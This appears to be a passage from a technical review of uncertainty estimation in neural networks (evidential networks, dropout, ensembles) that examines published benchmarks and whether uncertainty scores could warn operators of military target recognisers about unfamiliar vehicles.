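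Shen and colleagues showed that losses with very different justifications share this target. The Posterior Network's loss comes from a general theory of updating beliefs, and the Belief Matching loss comes from approximate Bayesian inference. A later version of the Prior Network uses a loss with a sharp target chosen by hand. On familiar images, all three losses are equivalent once their weights are matched.

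The formula describes the best possible result for a network that is flexible enough to reach it and has unlimited training data. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) give the version for a finite dataset in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. A network that fits its training set perfectly assigns exactly 1/λ units of evidence to each training image's label, so the uncertainty mass on those images is again K/(K + 1/λ).

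Real networks behaved much as the formula predicts. When Shen and colleagues trained on increasing amounts of data, test accuracy rose but the evidential networks' epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. With these networks, the engineer sets the amount of uncertainty itself. Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed rate faces a similar objection, but the engineer sets only the rate, and the spread of its predictions still depends on the trained weights.

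### How far the result covers the 2018 loss

The evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues differs from this analysis in two ways, since it uses squared error and removes the correct class's evidence before applying the penalty. The general theorem from Shen and colleagues does allow squared error. Among all distributions, the target then has a density proportional to

exp(−Σ (p_k − η_k)²/λ)

This is a bell curve centred on the true probabilities and cut off where a probability would be negative. It is not a Dirichlet distribution, and no simple formula gives the Dirichlet distribution closest to it. But it depends on λ and not on the number of images, so the objection still applies after the change of loss.

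Removing the correct class's evidence from the penalty makes a larger difference, and neither Shen and colleagues nor Carlotti and colleagues include this step in their analysis. For a clear image of a T-72, evidence for "T-72" then incurs no penalty, and each additional unit lowers the squared-error part of the loss. The optimal amount of evidence is therefore infinite, and the uncertainty mass drifts towards zero for as long as training continues instead of settling at K/(K + 1/λ). The coin analysis without a penalty thus describes clear images better than the fixed target does.

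The loss has the opposite effect on ambiguous images. Suppose a certain kind of image shows a BTR-60 half the time and a BTR-70 the other half. Whichever label appears, the loss penalizes evidence for the other. With ten classes and the penalty at full weight, the average loss is lowest at about 0.12 units of evidence for each of the two types, which gives an uncertainty mass of 0.98. A network must fit many images at once and may not reach these values, but the loss still pushes it toward them. For familiar images, the 2018 loss therefore makes the score respond to ambiguity, which is aleatoric uncertainty. An operator who set a threshold on this score could find many poor images of listed vehicles among the targets flagged as unfamiliar.

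The closed-form result thus applies directly to later evidential networks and only indirectly to the original network. In both cases, the score is not a count of the relevant training images.

### Why the score can still detect unfamiliar images

An evidential network can still be a good detector, because it only needs to score an unfamiliar vehicle higher than familiar ones, and the scale of the score does not matter. Jürgens and colleagues accept that many uses need only such relative comparisons, and suggest that this explains the strong published results. The most reasonable defence of the method is that the uncertainty mass is a useful heuristic, and Shen and colleagues agree that engineers can use it as an efficient detector of OOD images.

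Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks to energy-based detectors, which use the logits z_k of an ordinary classifier. The energy of an image is E = −ln Σ exp(z_k), where the sum is the denominator of softmax. A detector flags images with high energy, meaning a small sum. Some versions also train the classifier to give familiar images low energy and OOD images high energy.

An evidential network divides each Dirichlet parameter by the sum S in the same way. If its energy is −ln S, the uncertainty mass can be written as

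u = K/S = K exp(E)

The uncertainty mass rises whenever the energy rises, so the two scores rank all images identically and have the same AUROC. The penalty weight λ has the same role as the target energy. Training pushes S towards K + 1/λ on familiar images. If S stays closer to K on an unfamiliar image, the score separates the two.

Three of Shen and colleagues' experiments support this reading. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested them on four OOD datasets. Detection improved as λ decreased. This makes sense for an energy detector, because lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the target for S from 20 to 10,010, which leaves more room to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. A smaller λ has no obvious advantage if the goal is to express uncertainty accurately, since it only makes the network more certain about familiar images.

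They also replaced the loss with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of their targets. This loss doesn't rely on a divergence between distributions or a Bayesian argument, yet detection hardly changed. Much of the theory behind the usual losses therefore seems unnecessary for detection.

The other experiment shows the limits of the heuristic. Belief Matching could not separate three clusters of points in a plane from the empty space around them, because its loss requires high evidence at familiar points but does not constrain the evidence elsewhere. Networks with a density model or OOD training data did better.

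### Distilling many networks into one

Shen and colleagues attribute the fixed target to evidential training not accounting for uncertainty in the network's weights. Without that uncertainty, nothing in the data determines how wide the network's distribution should be. Ensembles and dropout do produce a spread of predictions, which distillation can transfer to a single evidential network.

The engineer trains the teachers, for instance 100 classifiers, and records the probabilities that each gives for every training image. The evidential network, or student, then learns Dirichlet parameters that make those probabilities as likely as possible. The student's distribution becomes narrow for images on which the teachers agree and wide for images on which they differ.

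Shen and colleagues compared three kinds of teacher: an ordinary deep ensemble of 100 networks, 100 dropout passes through a single network, and their own proposal, a form of bootstrap in which each of 100 networks trains on a different random 80% of the images. The table shows AUROC after training on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, with mutual information as the score. Distorted images of known classes count as OOD in these tests, although they are a case of covariate shift.

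| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Distorted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network of 2018 | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| Belief Matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Posterior Network | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.968 |
| Prior Network, later version | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Distilled dropout | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
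| Distilled bootstrap | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

The distilled bootstrap was best on clothing and TinyImageNet, but Belief Matching, which uses no teachers, matched or slightly beat it on the other two datasets. Distilled dropout was worse than the 2018 network on every dataset. A properly defined uncertainty therefore brought only a small gain on CIFAR-10.

The gain was larger for networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With differential entropy as the score, the distilled ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.832 on TinyImageNet and 0.820 on house numbers, compared with 0.735 and 0.682 for the 2018 network. Using more teachers also improved the distilled bootstrap, particularly on this harder task.

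The Prior Network's poor result is surprising because Malinin and Gales had reported values above 0.94 for the original version on house numbers and TinyImageNet. Shen and colleagues traced the conflict to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features using the statistics of each training batch, and found that removing it improved detection. They also examined the Posterior Network with only two features, so they could plot them. The density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions, as it should, but many unfamiliar images had features in the same region as the familiar ones.

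Distillation answers the objection about data, since the distilled bootstrap's uncertainty fell steadily and its accuracy rose as the training set grew. Its weakness for military use is that the student learns only from the teachers' outputs on familiar images. Shen and colleagues assume that the teachers would disagree about unfamiliar images, and the student must then extend that disagreement to vehicles that neither it nor the teachers were trained on.

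### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Some recent repairs address problems that the four critiques did not raise, such as the vanishing gradient at zero evidence. If all ten inputs to the 2018 network's final ReLU units are negative for a training image, the evidence is zero, and a small change in the weights leaves it at zero. The loss is high, at 0.98, but its gradient is zero, so the network learns nothing from that image.

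Replacing the ReLU units with an exponential function, e = exp(z), helps only in part. The slope of that function equals the evidence, so learning is slow where evidence is scarce. A remedy is to add the term −u ln e to the loss, where e is the evidence for the correct label and the software treats u as a constant. The slope of this term with respect to z is −u, which is close to −1 when there is almost no evidence. Generalised evidential learning, from 2025, pairs output functions with added terms of this kind. It answers the objection that some training images are wasted, but the evidence still does not correspond to a number of images. A term that always rewards more evidence for the correct label also does not limit overconfidence.

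Flexible evidential learning, also from 2025, replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a broader family. A Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all at least 1 has at most one peak, so it cannot express the belief that a vehicle is either clearly a T-72 or clearly a BMP-2, which would take two peaks. The broader family addresses this limitation but would not by itself remove the fixed target, because the derivation above allows Q to be any distribution. With the same cross-entropy loss and penalty, a more flexible network would still settle on the Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + η_k/λ.

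The density-informed pseudo-counts of Carlotti and colleagues attack the fixed target directly. They want uncertainty to be high where training data are sparse and to vanish as data accumulate. Their Dirichlet parameters are

α_k = 1 + n · d(x) · P(k | x)

when the prior is flat. Here n is the number of training images, d(x) estimates how densely they lie around image x, and P(k | x) is the class probability from an ordinary classifier. The product n · d(x) takes the place of the constant 1/λ. Carlotti and colleagues proved that the distribution settles on the true class probabilities as n grows, provided that both estimates become accurate. This meets the requirement that the 2022 critique said evidential losses violate.

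Carlotti and colleagues' method, like the Posterior Network, derives evidence from density. The Posterior Network estimates a separate density for each class and trains these densities together with the features. Carlotti and colleagues instead estimate one density for all classes and train it separately from the classifier, so their method works with any existing classifier.

The product is only loosely a count, because a density must be multiplied by a volume to give a number of images, and the formula leaves the volume out. The amount of evidence now responds correctly to more data, but it still depends on the arbitrary scale of the features. Carlotti and colleagues estimate density over 640 features for CIFAR-10, and doubling every feature would divide the density by 2^640. The ranking of images would stay the same, but the uncertainty mass would change greatly.

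They compared the method with others on CIFAR-10. Re-EDL is a 2025 revision of the 2018 network.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network of 2018 | 75.4% | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Re-EDL | 89.4% | 0.860 | 0.910 |
| Posterior Network | 81.7% | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.3% | 0.883 | 0.880 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1% | 0.907 | 0.963 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.966 |

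With one pass per image, the repaired network detected unfamiliar photographs about as well as the ensemble. The comparison with the 2018 network is less reliable. That network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across runs, which suggests that training often went wrong. The same method scored 0.752 on house numbers in this comparison but 0.962 in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, a difference larger than most of the gaps between methods in either table.

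Carlotti and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Without the density estimate, the AUROC fell to 0.504 on CIFAR-100 and 0.501 on house numbers, which is about chance. The theory predicts this, since the total evidence is then the same for every image. Without the classifier, the AUROC stayed at 0.900 and 0.969. All the detection therefore comes from the density estimate, and the Dirichlet distribution only converts it into an uncertainty mass. Like the Posterior Network, the repaired network is thus weak at flagging unlisted tanks whose features resemble those of a T-72.

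Their hardest test is also the most similar to using a familiar sensor to observe a type of vehicle the network wasn't trained on. They trained networks on spectra of galaxies and quasars from the LAMOST telescope and used spectra of stars from the same telescope as the unfamiliar class. The deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.743 and the density-informed network 0.679, although both classified 89.3% of the familiar spectra correctly. Monte Carlo dropout and the 2018 evidential network scored 0.497 and 0.493, no better than guessing.

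## Public benchmarks of uncertainty under distribution shift

A recogniser that makes more errors on unfamiliar data can still be useful if its uncertainty score rises enough to warn the operator. Researchers can test whether it does on civilian data, where they control how much the test images differ from the training images. In most of these experiments the score rises, but too little to reflect the increase in errors.

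### How the tests work

Researchers usually train a network on one public dataset, such as the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and then test it on images increasingly unlike the training data. They first use copies of the test photographs that software has corrupted with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion at severities from 1 to 5. They then use near-OOD images, such as those in CIFAR-100, and far-OOD images, such as house numbers.

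A blurred photograph of a horse still shows a horse, so researchers can measure accuracy on corrupted images and compare it with the network's confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group the network's answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a network gives 100 labels with 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 0.20. When images show classes that were not in the training data, none of the network's labels can be right, so researchers check only whether the uncertainty score is higher than on familiar images.

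Software corruptions alter the pixels of a finished photograph, unlike the changes that a military sensor meets, such as a steeper radar angle that changes the length of a tank's shadow. They also leave the class unchanged, so detecting them is a different problem from detecting new classes, as *GEM-FI* (2026) points out. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests dropout and ensembles on a more realistic change, with tissue slides from one manufacturer's scanners as the familiar images and slides from two other manufacturers' scanners as the shifted images.

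Results on colour photographs may also fail to carry over to other sensors. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find tumours in colour images of stained prostate tissue and in infrared images of the same tissue. The infrared images contained enough information to generate virtual stained images, and a network did almost as well on these as on real ones. But networks trained directly on infrared classified 76.4% of test images correctly, compared with 83.9% for colour. Removing all spatial detail from the infrared images lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks had learned almost nothing useful about shape.

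All 11 estimators of epistemic uncertainty that Oh and colleagues tried also worked worse on infrared. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on colour benchmarks, but it doesn't predict how the three methods would perform on thermal images of vehicles. The estimators use a single network's features, logits or gradients, and the images had ten mid-infrared bands, unlike those from an ordinary thermal camera.

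### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google and DeepMind set the pattern for later tests in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They compared dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several other methods on images, text and advertising data. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, each at five severities. Calibration worsened for every method as the corruption became more severe.

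The table gives the median calibration error across the corrupted versions of each dataset, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded. Temperature scaling is a correction that divides all the logits by one number, chosen using familiar images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
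| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout matched the ensemble on typical CIFAR-10 corruptions but fell behind on the harder ones. The results for temperature scaling show that good calibration on familiar images did not predict good calibration under shift. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help at medium or high severity, so the ensemble's advantage did not come merely from its size. Five members were enough to gain most of that advantage.

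The position of the dropout layer mattered a lot. CIFAR-10 networks with dropout only before the last layer were slightly worse calibrated than ordinary ones. Lekhak and colleagues placed dropout in the same position in their landmine classifier.

Ensembles did not perform best on every dataset. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a method that learns a separate distribution for each weight did best. On the advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing category labels at random, and dropout overtook the ensemble on Brier score once they replaced more than 60%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer.

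"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) includes a test on bacterial DNA that resembles the problem of vehicles missing from the training set. Networks trained on ten classes of bacteria were tested on a mixture of those and 60 others. The deep ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its answers with at least 90% confidence were right. An operator who accepted only those answers would still have received many wrong labels.

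### Newer comparisons by severity

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2019 design with a different network, ResNet-18. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on clean photographs, the most heavily corrupted photographs and images of house numbers. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closely related to mutual information.

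| Measure | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy, severity 5 | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Calibration error, clean | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Calibration error, severity 5 | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Entropy, clean | 0.073 | 0.120 | 0.136 |
| Entropy, severity 5 | 0.327 | 0.449 | 0.593 |
| Entropy, house numbers | 0.480 | 0.608 | 0.829 |
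| Disagreement, clean | – | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Disagreement, severity 5 | – | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| Disagreement, house numbers | – | 0.122 | 0.277 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 |

Every score rose with the shift, and these figures allow a rough estimate of whether it rose enough. In a calibrated network, average uncertainty (one minus average confidence) equals the error rate. At severity 5, the ensemble had an error rate of 42.5% and a calibration error of 0.206, so its average uncertainty was about 22% if it was overconfident at every level of confidence. The same calculation gives 17% for dropout, which had an error rate of 42.2%, and 12% for the single network, which had an error rate of 44.2%. The ensemble's average uncertainty was thus about half its error rate, and the single network's was about a quarter.

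If an uncertainty score rises too little on unfamiliar images but still ranks them above familiar ones, a lower threshold can partly compensate. In the test with images of house numbers, the ensemble's ranking was better than the single network's, and dropout's was slightly worse. None of the ten classes was correct for these images, yet the ensemble's average entropy was at most 36% of the maximum possible.

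Results also vary with the network and its training. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports a calibration error above 16% for an ensemble of four networks on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs. With a pre-trained vision transformer on corrupted ImageNet photographs, the ensemble's error was about 1% to 2%, while a single model's rose from 4% to 10%. Pre-training may account for much of the lower error, but the two tests also differ in network design and dataset.

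The July 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still treats ensembles as the standard for comparison, but adds that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. An engineer who compares an ensemble with an uncalibrated single network may therefore overestimate what the extra networks contribute.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) tests how well evidential networks distinguish corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs from clean ones at all five corruption severities, using a score based on the highest class probability. It reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be 50% for random guessing with equal numbers of corrupted and clean photographs.

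| Method | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 56.4% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 69.9% | 75.0% |
| Evidential network of 2018 | 54.8% | 59.0% | 62.5% | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| Flexible evidential learning | 59.0% | 65.1% | 69.5% | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Possibilistic network | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.8% | 74.3% | 79.7% |

The 2018 evidential network did worse than an ordinary network at every severity of corruption, and the gap widened as severity increased. Newer variants did better than both, but only by a few points. The test leaves out the uncertainty mass, which is the evidential network's own score, so it does not show how well that score would have performed. All results except those for the possibilistic method come from an earlier paper, so small differences between that method and the others are less reliable.

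A high value here is not always desirable, because a network may label a lightly corrupted photograph correctly. The low values at severity 1 are therefore less worrying than those at severity 5, where the networks that Zamyatin and colleagues trained mislabelled more than 40% of the photographs.

### Unfamiliar objects on the road

Road scenes test new classes in a more realistic setting. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (2025), Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues trained a network on 2,975 images of city streets to label every pixel as road, car or another known class. They tested on three datasets whether its uncertainty revealed objects from other classes. LostAndFound has 1,203 images with small obstacles on the road, RoadObstacle21 has 412 images with a wider range of obstacles and situations, and RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images of unusual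 objects.

The table gives average precision, also called the area under the precision–recall curve, in per cent. Random guessing would give a score equal to the percentage of pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects, which is low for small obstacles.

| Method | LostAndFound | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 2.9 | 1.1 | 17.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.8 | 4.9 | 28.9 |
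| Highest softmax probability | 30.1 | 15.7 | 28.0 |
| Softmax entropy | 47.1 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Evidential, squared error only | 25.7 | 1.6 | 33.4 |
| Evidential, Wasserstein loss and squared error | 50.4 | 30.7 | 54.3 |
| Evidential, all four loss terms | 53.6 | 2.8 | 43.6 |

On LostAndFound, the ensemble did little better than random guessing. At the threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels, it also flagged 82% of the other pixels, where random guessing would flag 95%. At the same detection rate, dropout flagged 36% and plain softmax entropy 22%. This reverses the usual order on CIFAR-10, where ensembles do best.

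The reversal is hard to interpret because Brosch and colleagues do not state where the baseline results came from. They describe how they trained their own network, but they do not describe training an ensemble or a dropout network or state which score they computed from either. They follow the protocol of a public benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan. If they took the baselines from earlier results on it, the networks may differ in design and accuracy as well as in how they measure uncertainty. The table would then be weak evidence that ensembles fail on roads and would not help explain why.

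The evidential results also depend heavily on the loss. The Wasserstein loss penalises only the expected probability assigned to the wrong classes. The other terms are squared error, a penalty on evidence and a term that favours similar outputs for neighbouring pixels. With squared error alone, the evidential network scored well below softmax entropy on LostAndFound. Brosch and colleagues tried 11 combinations of loss terms and used LostAndFound results to choose among them. The score of 53.6 was the best of the 11, so it probably overstates performance on new data.

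The same combination scored only 2.8 on RoadObstacle21. That figure may be a copying error, because a neighbouring combination has identical results on all five measures there. But two other similar combinations scored 4.9 and 8.8, also far below softmax entropy's 28.4. The simpler pairing of Wasserstein loss and squared error was more consistent and beat entropy on all three datasets.

### Automotive radar

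Kulkarni and Reddy (2026), in *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, compared an ensemble of three networks with one evidential network on simulated car-radar data. Each network classified a small patch of data as containing zero, one or two vehicles and estimated their angles. The evidential network used a counterpart of the Dirichlet approach for continuous values such as angles. On familiar data, it counted the vehicles correctly 91.0% of the time, compared with 92.0% to 93.1% for the ensemble's members.

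To simulate damage to the radar, the researchers replaced up to eight of its 16 antenna channels with noise. The evidential network separated the altered data from the reference data with an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.991, compared with 0.941 to 0.959 for the ensemble. These values do not measure warning ability, however, because the "risk" score behind them includes the true answer:

Risk = √(Σ [(estimated angle − true angle)² + σ²])

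The sum covers the two vehicles, and σ is the network's uncertainty about each angle. Suppose each angle is wrong by 30° but σ is only 4°. The risk is then 43°, which counts in the AUROC as detecting the altered data, even though the network was confident in its wrong angles. A radar in use could not compute this risk because it would not have the true angles.

The uncertainty σ, which a radar could compute, rose under shift. The ensemble's σ was between about 4° and 10° on familiar data and reached 80° on the hardest shifted data, which combined longer range, stronger noise and a simulated reflection effect. The evidential network's σ was higher than the ensemble's on familiar data and rose more gradually. Both methods gave some warning of severe signal damage, but the study included no new class of target.

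### An ensemble that tracked its errors

A climate study gives the best evidence that disagreement between networks can follow errors under distribution shift. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, and its cool counterpart, La Niña. The networks received three months of simulated ocean temperature, heat and wind data and predicted one of four ocean states for each of the next 24 months.

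One ensemble was trained only on simulated data for 1850 to 1949. Its errors began to grow in the early to middle 21st century as the simulated climate changed, and the disagreement among its members grew with them from about 2040. Both rose much less in an ensemble whose training data extended to 2098. The disagreement thus reflected a lack of relevant training data, which is what epistemic uncertainty should measure.

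By contrast, the mean entropy of the individual networks, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, fell slightly under the changed climate for forecasts more than about ten months ahead. The average network became more confident while making more errors, which would have misled an operator using that score.

McAfee and Barnes caution that disagreement does not predict the size of the error. Their formula makes the reason clear. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' class probabilities, added over the classes, which gives an exact relation:

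average Brier score of the members = Brier score of the ensemble + disagreement

Three ensemble members might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 to T-72 and the rest to BMP-2. If the vehicle is a T-72, the members' average Brier score is 0.713 and the ensemble's is 0.500. The difference, 0.213, is their disagreement. If all three members instead assign 0.95 to the wrong label, each member and the ensemble score 1.805, so the disagreement is zero. Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that averaging removes and doesn't reflect errors that all members share.

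In the climate study, the ensemble members evidently did not share all their errors. The shift was gradual and changed the inputs, but there were still only four ocean states to predict. Even so, errors grew most when forecasts started from La Niña conditions, while disagreement among the members rose by similar amounts whatever the starting state.

### Why scores rise too little

One explanation is that ensemble members learn the same features and so make the same mistakes. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) reports this in networks for linked data such as molecules and road maps. Separately trained members converged on very similar predictions, an effect the paper calls "epistemic collapse".

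For classification, Vieira and colleagues' ensembles raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1% over a single network, compared with roughly 20% in well-known image benchmarks. Using ten members instead of five hardly changed the results, and the gains were no larger under covariate shift. In a test on traffic speeds, the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at points in the training data. Vieira and colleagues link the lack of disagreement among members to the way these networks repeatedly mix each point's features with those of its neighbours. Image recognisers work differently, so the effect may differ in size, but the study shows that different random starts do not guarantee disagreement.

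Dropout has a related weakness in image networks. Neighbouring units in a convolutional layer carry similar information, so switching off scattered units removes little of it. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) describes alternatives that switch off whole blocks of units or entire layers. In tests on object detectors, the paper's layer-skipping method gave slightly better calibration than ordinary dropout.

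Zamyatin and colleagues tested the effect of sharing weights directly, using BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive ensemble whose members share one set of weights and differ only in small multipliers. At severity 5, its members' disagreement was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for separately trained members. On house numbers its AUROC was 0.888, about the same as a single network's 0.893. Sharing weights removed nearly all the disagreement, as this explanation predicts. But separately trained members improved the AUROC over a single network by only 0.03 and were still overconfident on corrupted photographs, so shared weights cannot be the whole reason.

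Another explanation is that new classes that closely resemble known ones may activate the same features, so that no score computed from those features can separate them. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, a study with a co-author at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, using images of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. They trained each network on 90 to 200 types from one group, then tested it on held-out types from the same group (near-OOD) and on the other groups (far-OOD). An aircraft recogniser, for example, had to flag both held-out aircraft types and birds.

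With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, most detectors caught more than about 80% of the far images. On three of the four datasets, every detector caught fewer than 30% of the near images. In plots of the network's features, many images of held-out types lay very close to the clusters of known types or inside them. Training on a large, varied set of other images helped with far images but hardly at all with near ones.

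This experiment isolates the effect of similarity because it changes only the unfamiliar images and keeps the same network and score. It did not include dropout, ensembles or evidential networks, but these would have the same difficulty with an unlisted tank. The drop in detection was far larger than the improvement Zamyatin and colleagues found from training separate members. The measures and datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that similarity to known classes matters more than having independent members. The ensemble's lead on the star spectra of Carlotti and colleagues suggests that independent members can still help.

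The remaining explanation is that many scores mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. In the climate study, the same networks produced separate estimates of the two on the same inputs. Disagreement among the networks rose with the shift while their individual entropy fell at long forecast times, so a score that combined them would have given a weaker warning. Mixing cannot explain the overconfidence on corrupted photographs in the same way, because entropy and disagreement both rose there and the ensemble's confidence was still too high.

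## Defence programme claims and tests on optical and infrared images

Defence laboratories helped pay for research on uncertainty scores and told military audiences that the scores would show when a recogniser became unreliable. Researchers have since tried Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and evidential networks on images of drones, painted targets and landmines. In these tests, they reported no figures for target types left out of training. Two groups left whole vehicle types out of training, using the US Army's infrared images, but they tested other methods.

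### What the programmes promised

The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the 2018 paper that introduced the evidential network. Lance Kaplan, one of the paper's three authors, worked at the laboratory. Sensoy and colleagues opened the paper with a civilian example, asking whether a network trained on handwritten digits could respond "I do not know" to a picture of a cat.

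*Uncertainty-Aware AI&ML for Effective Decision Making* (Kaplan, 2018), a slide briefing to industry on 21 August 2018, describes the Army's lack of machine learning that copes with small samples, "dirty" data, clutter and deception on very small, light, low-power hardware. Its example is a choice among three routes through an area with two rival groups. In one case, a route has a belief of 0.21 in "safe" and 0.77 in "dangerous", with an uncertainty mass of 0.02. In another case, a route has a belief of 0.02 in "safe" and 0.50 in "dangerous", with an uncertainty mass of 0.48. Dividing the uncertainty mass equally between the two answers gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.78 on the first route and 0.74 on the second. A commander who received only those probabilities would treat the routes alike, although nearly half the belief about the second is uncommitted.

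That example concerns linked beliefs about events, not a neural network that labels images. The slide on evidential neural networks shows one trained on digits and tested on letters.

The Army Research Laboratory's press release *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (August 2021) describes work with universities to train neural networks to report high confidence only when they are right. In it, an Army researcher cites aided target recognition, in which software helps a person identify targets, as an application. The release does not specify an uncertainty method or give test results.

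The Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences programme (DAIS), a US–UK research alliance, makes the most specific promise. Its undated summary, *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, says that evidential learning applies to "numerous target classification systems" and lets them alert decision makers when their recommendations are no longer reliable, so that decision makers can rely on a system "only when it is reliable".

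An alert needs a score that rises when the recogniser processes something unfamiliar. Relying on the system only when it is reliable is a stricter condition, because every answer with a low score must also be trustworthy. A single unlisted tank confidently labelled "T-72" would violate that condition. According to the summary, researchers had tested the initial methods on simulated and academic data, and relevant military datasets still had to be developed.

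### The 2024 follow-up on costly mistakes

Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) returned to the evidential network six years later in *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification*. The data were again academic: handwritten digits, CIFAR photographs and ImageNet. They first took ordinary pretrained networks and trained them for ten more epochs with the evidential loss. This would suit a military user who has a working recogniser and does not want to train a new one from scratch.

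They measured uncertainty by the area under the cumulative distribution of entropy, as a share of the maximum possible area. Subtracting that share from one gives the average entropy as a share of its maximum, so their results convert directly into the averages below. The unfamiliar images are CIFAR-100 photographs in both cases.

| Network | Familiar, right label | Familiar, wrong label | Unfamiliar |
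|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before | 2.6% | 22.4% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, after | 4.7% | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet, before | 18.5% | 39.9% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet, after | 18.1% | 64.3% | 69.8% |

Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, and entropy rose sharply on the images that should produce high uncertainty. But averages alone are not enough to work out how many familiar images a threshold would flag. The CIFAR-10 network was also slightly more uncertain about familiar images it misclassified than about images from unfamiliar classes, so an operator could not tell from a high score whether the image was unfamiliar or the network had misclassified a familiar one.

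The tuned networks also performed better when combined. When the researchers joined a CIFAR-10 classifier to a CIFAR-100 classifier, accuracy over all 110 classes was 73.5% with evidential tuning and 62.4% without it. Entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.782 for the tuned pair and 0.323 for the untuned pair. The lower value is worse than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the untuned pair's higher average entropy for wrong answers (32%) than for right ones (25%).

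The main new idea is to account for how harmful each error would be, since mistaking a truck for a tank may be far worse than mistaking one tank for another. The 2018 network adds 1 to the evidence for each of the K classes. The new version adds the same total, but learns to give more of it to labels that would do less harm if wrong. The weight of these added counts in the final probabilities is K/S, the uncertainty mass.

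Suppose a ten-class recogniser assigns all ten added counts to "truck" and all its evidence to "T-72". "T-72" wins by 0.80 to 0.20 with 40 units of evidence, but "truck" wins by 0.67 to 0.33 with five. "Truck", the cautious label, wins only when there are fewer than ten units of evidence, which is equivalent to an uncertainty mass above 0.5.

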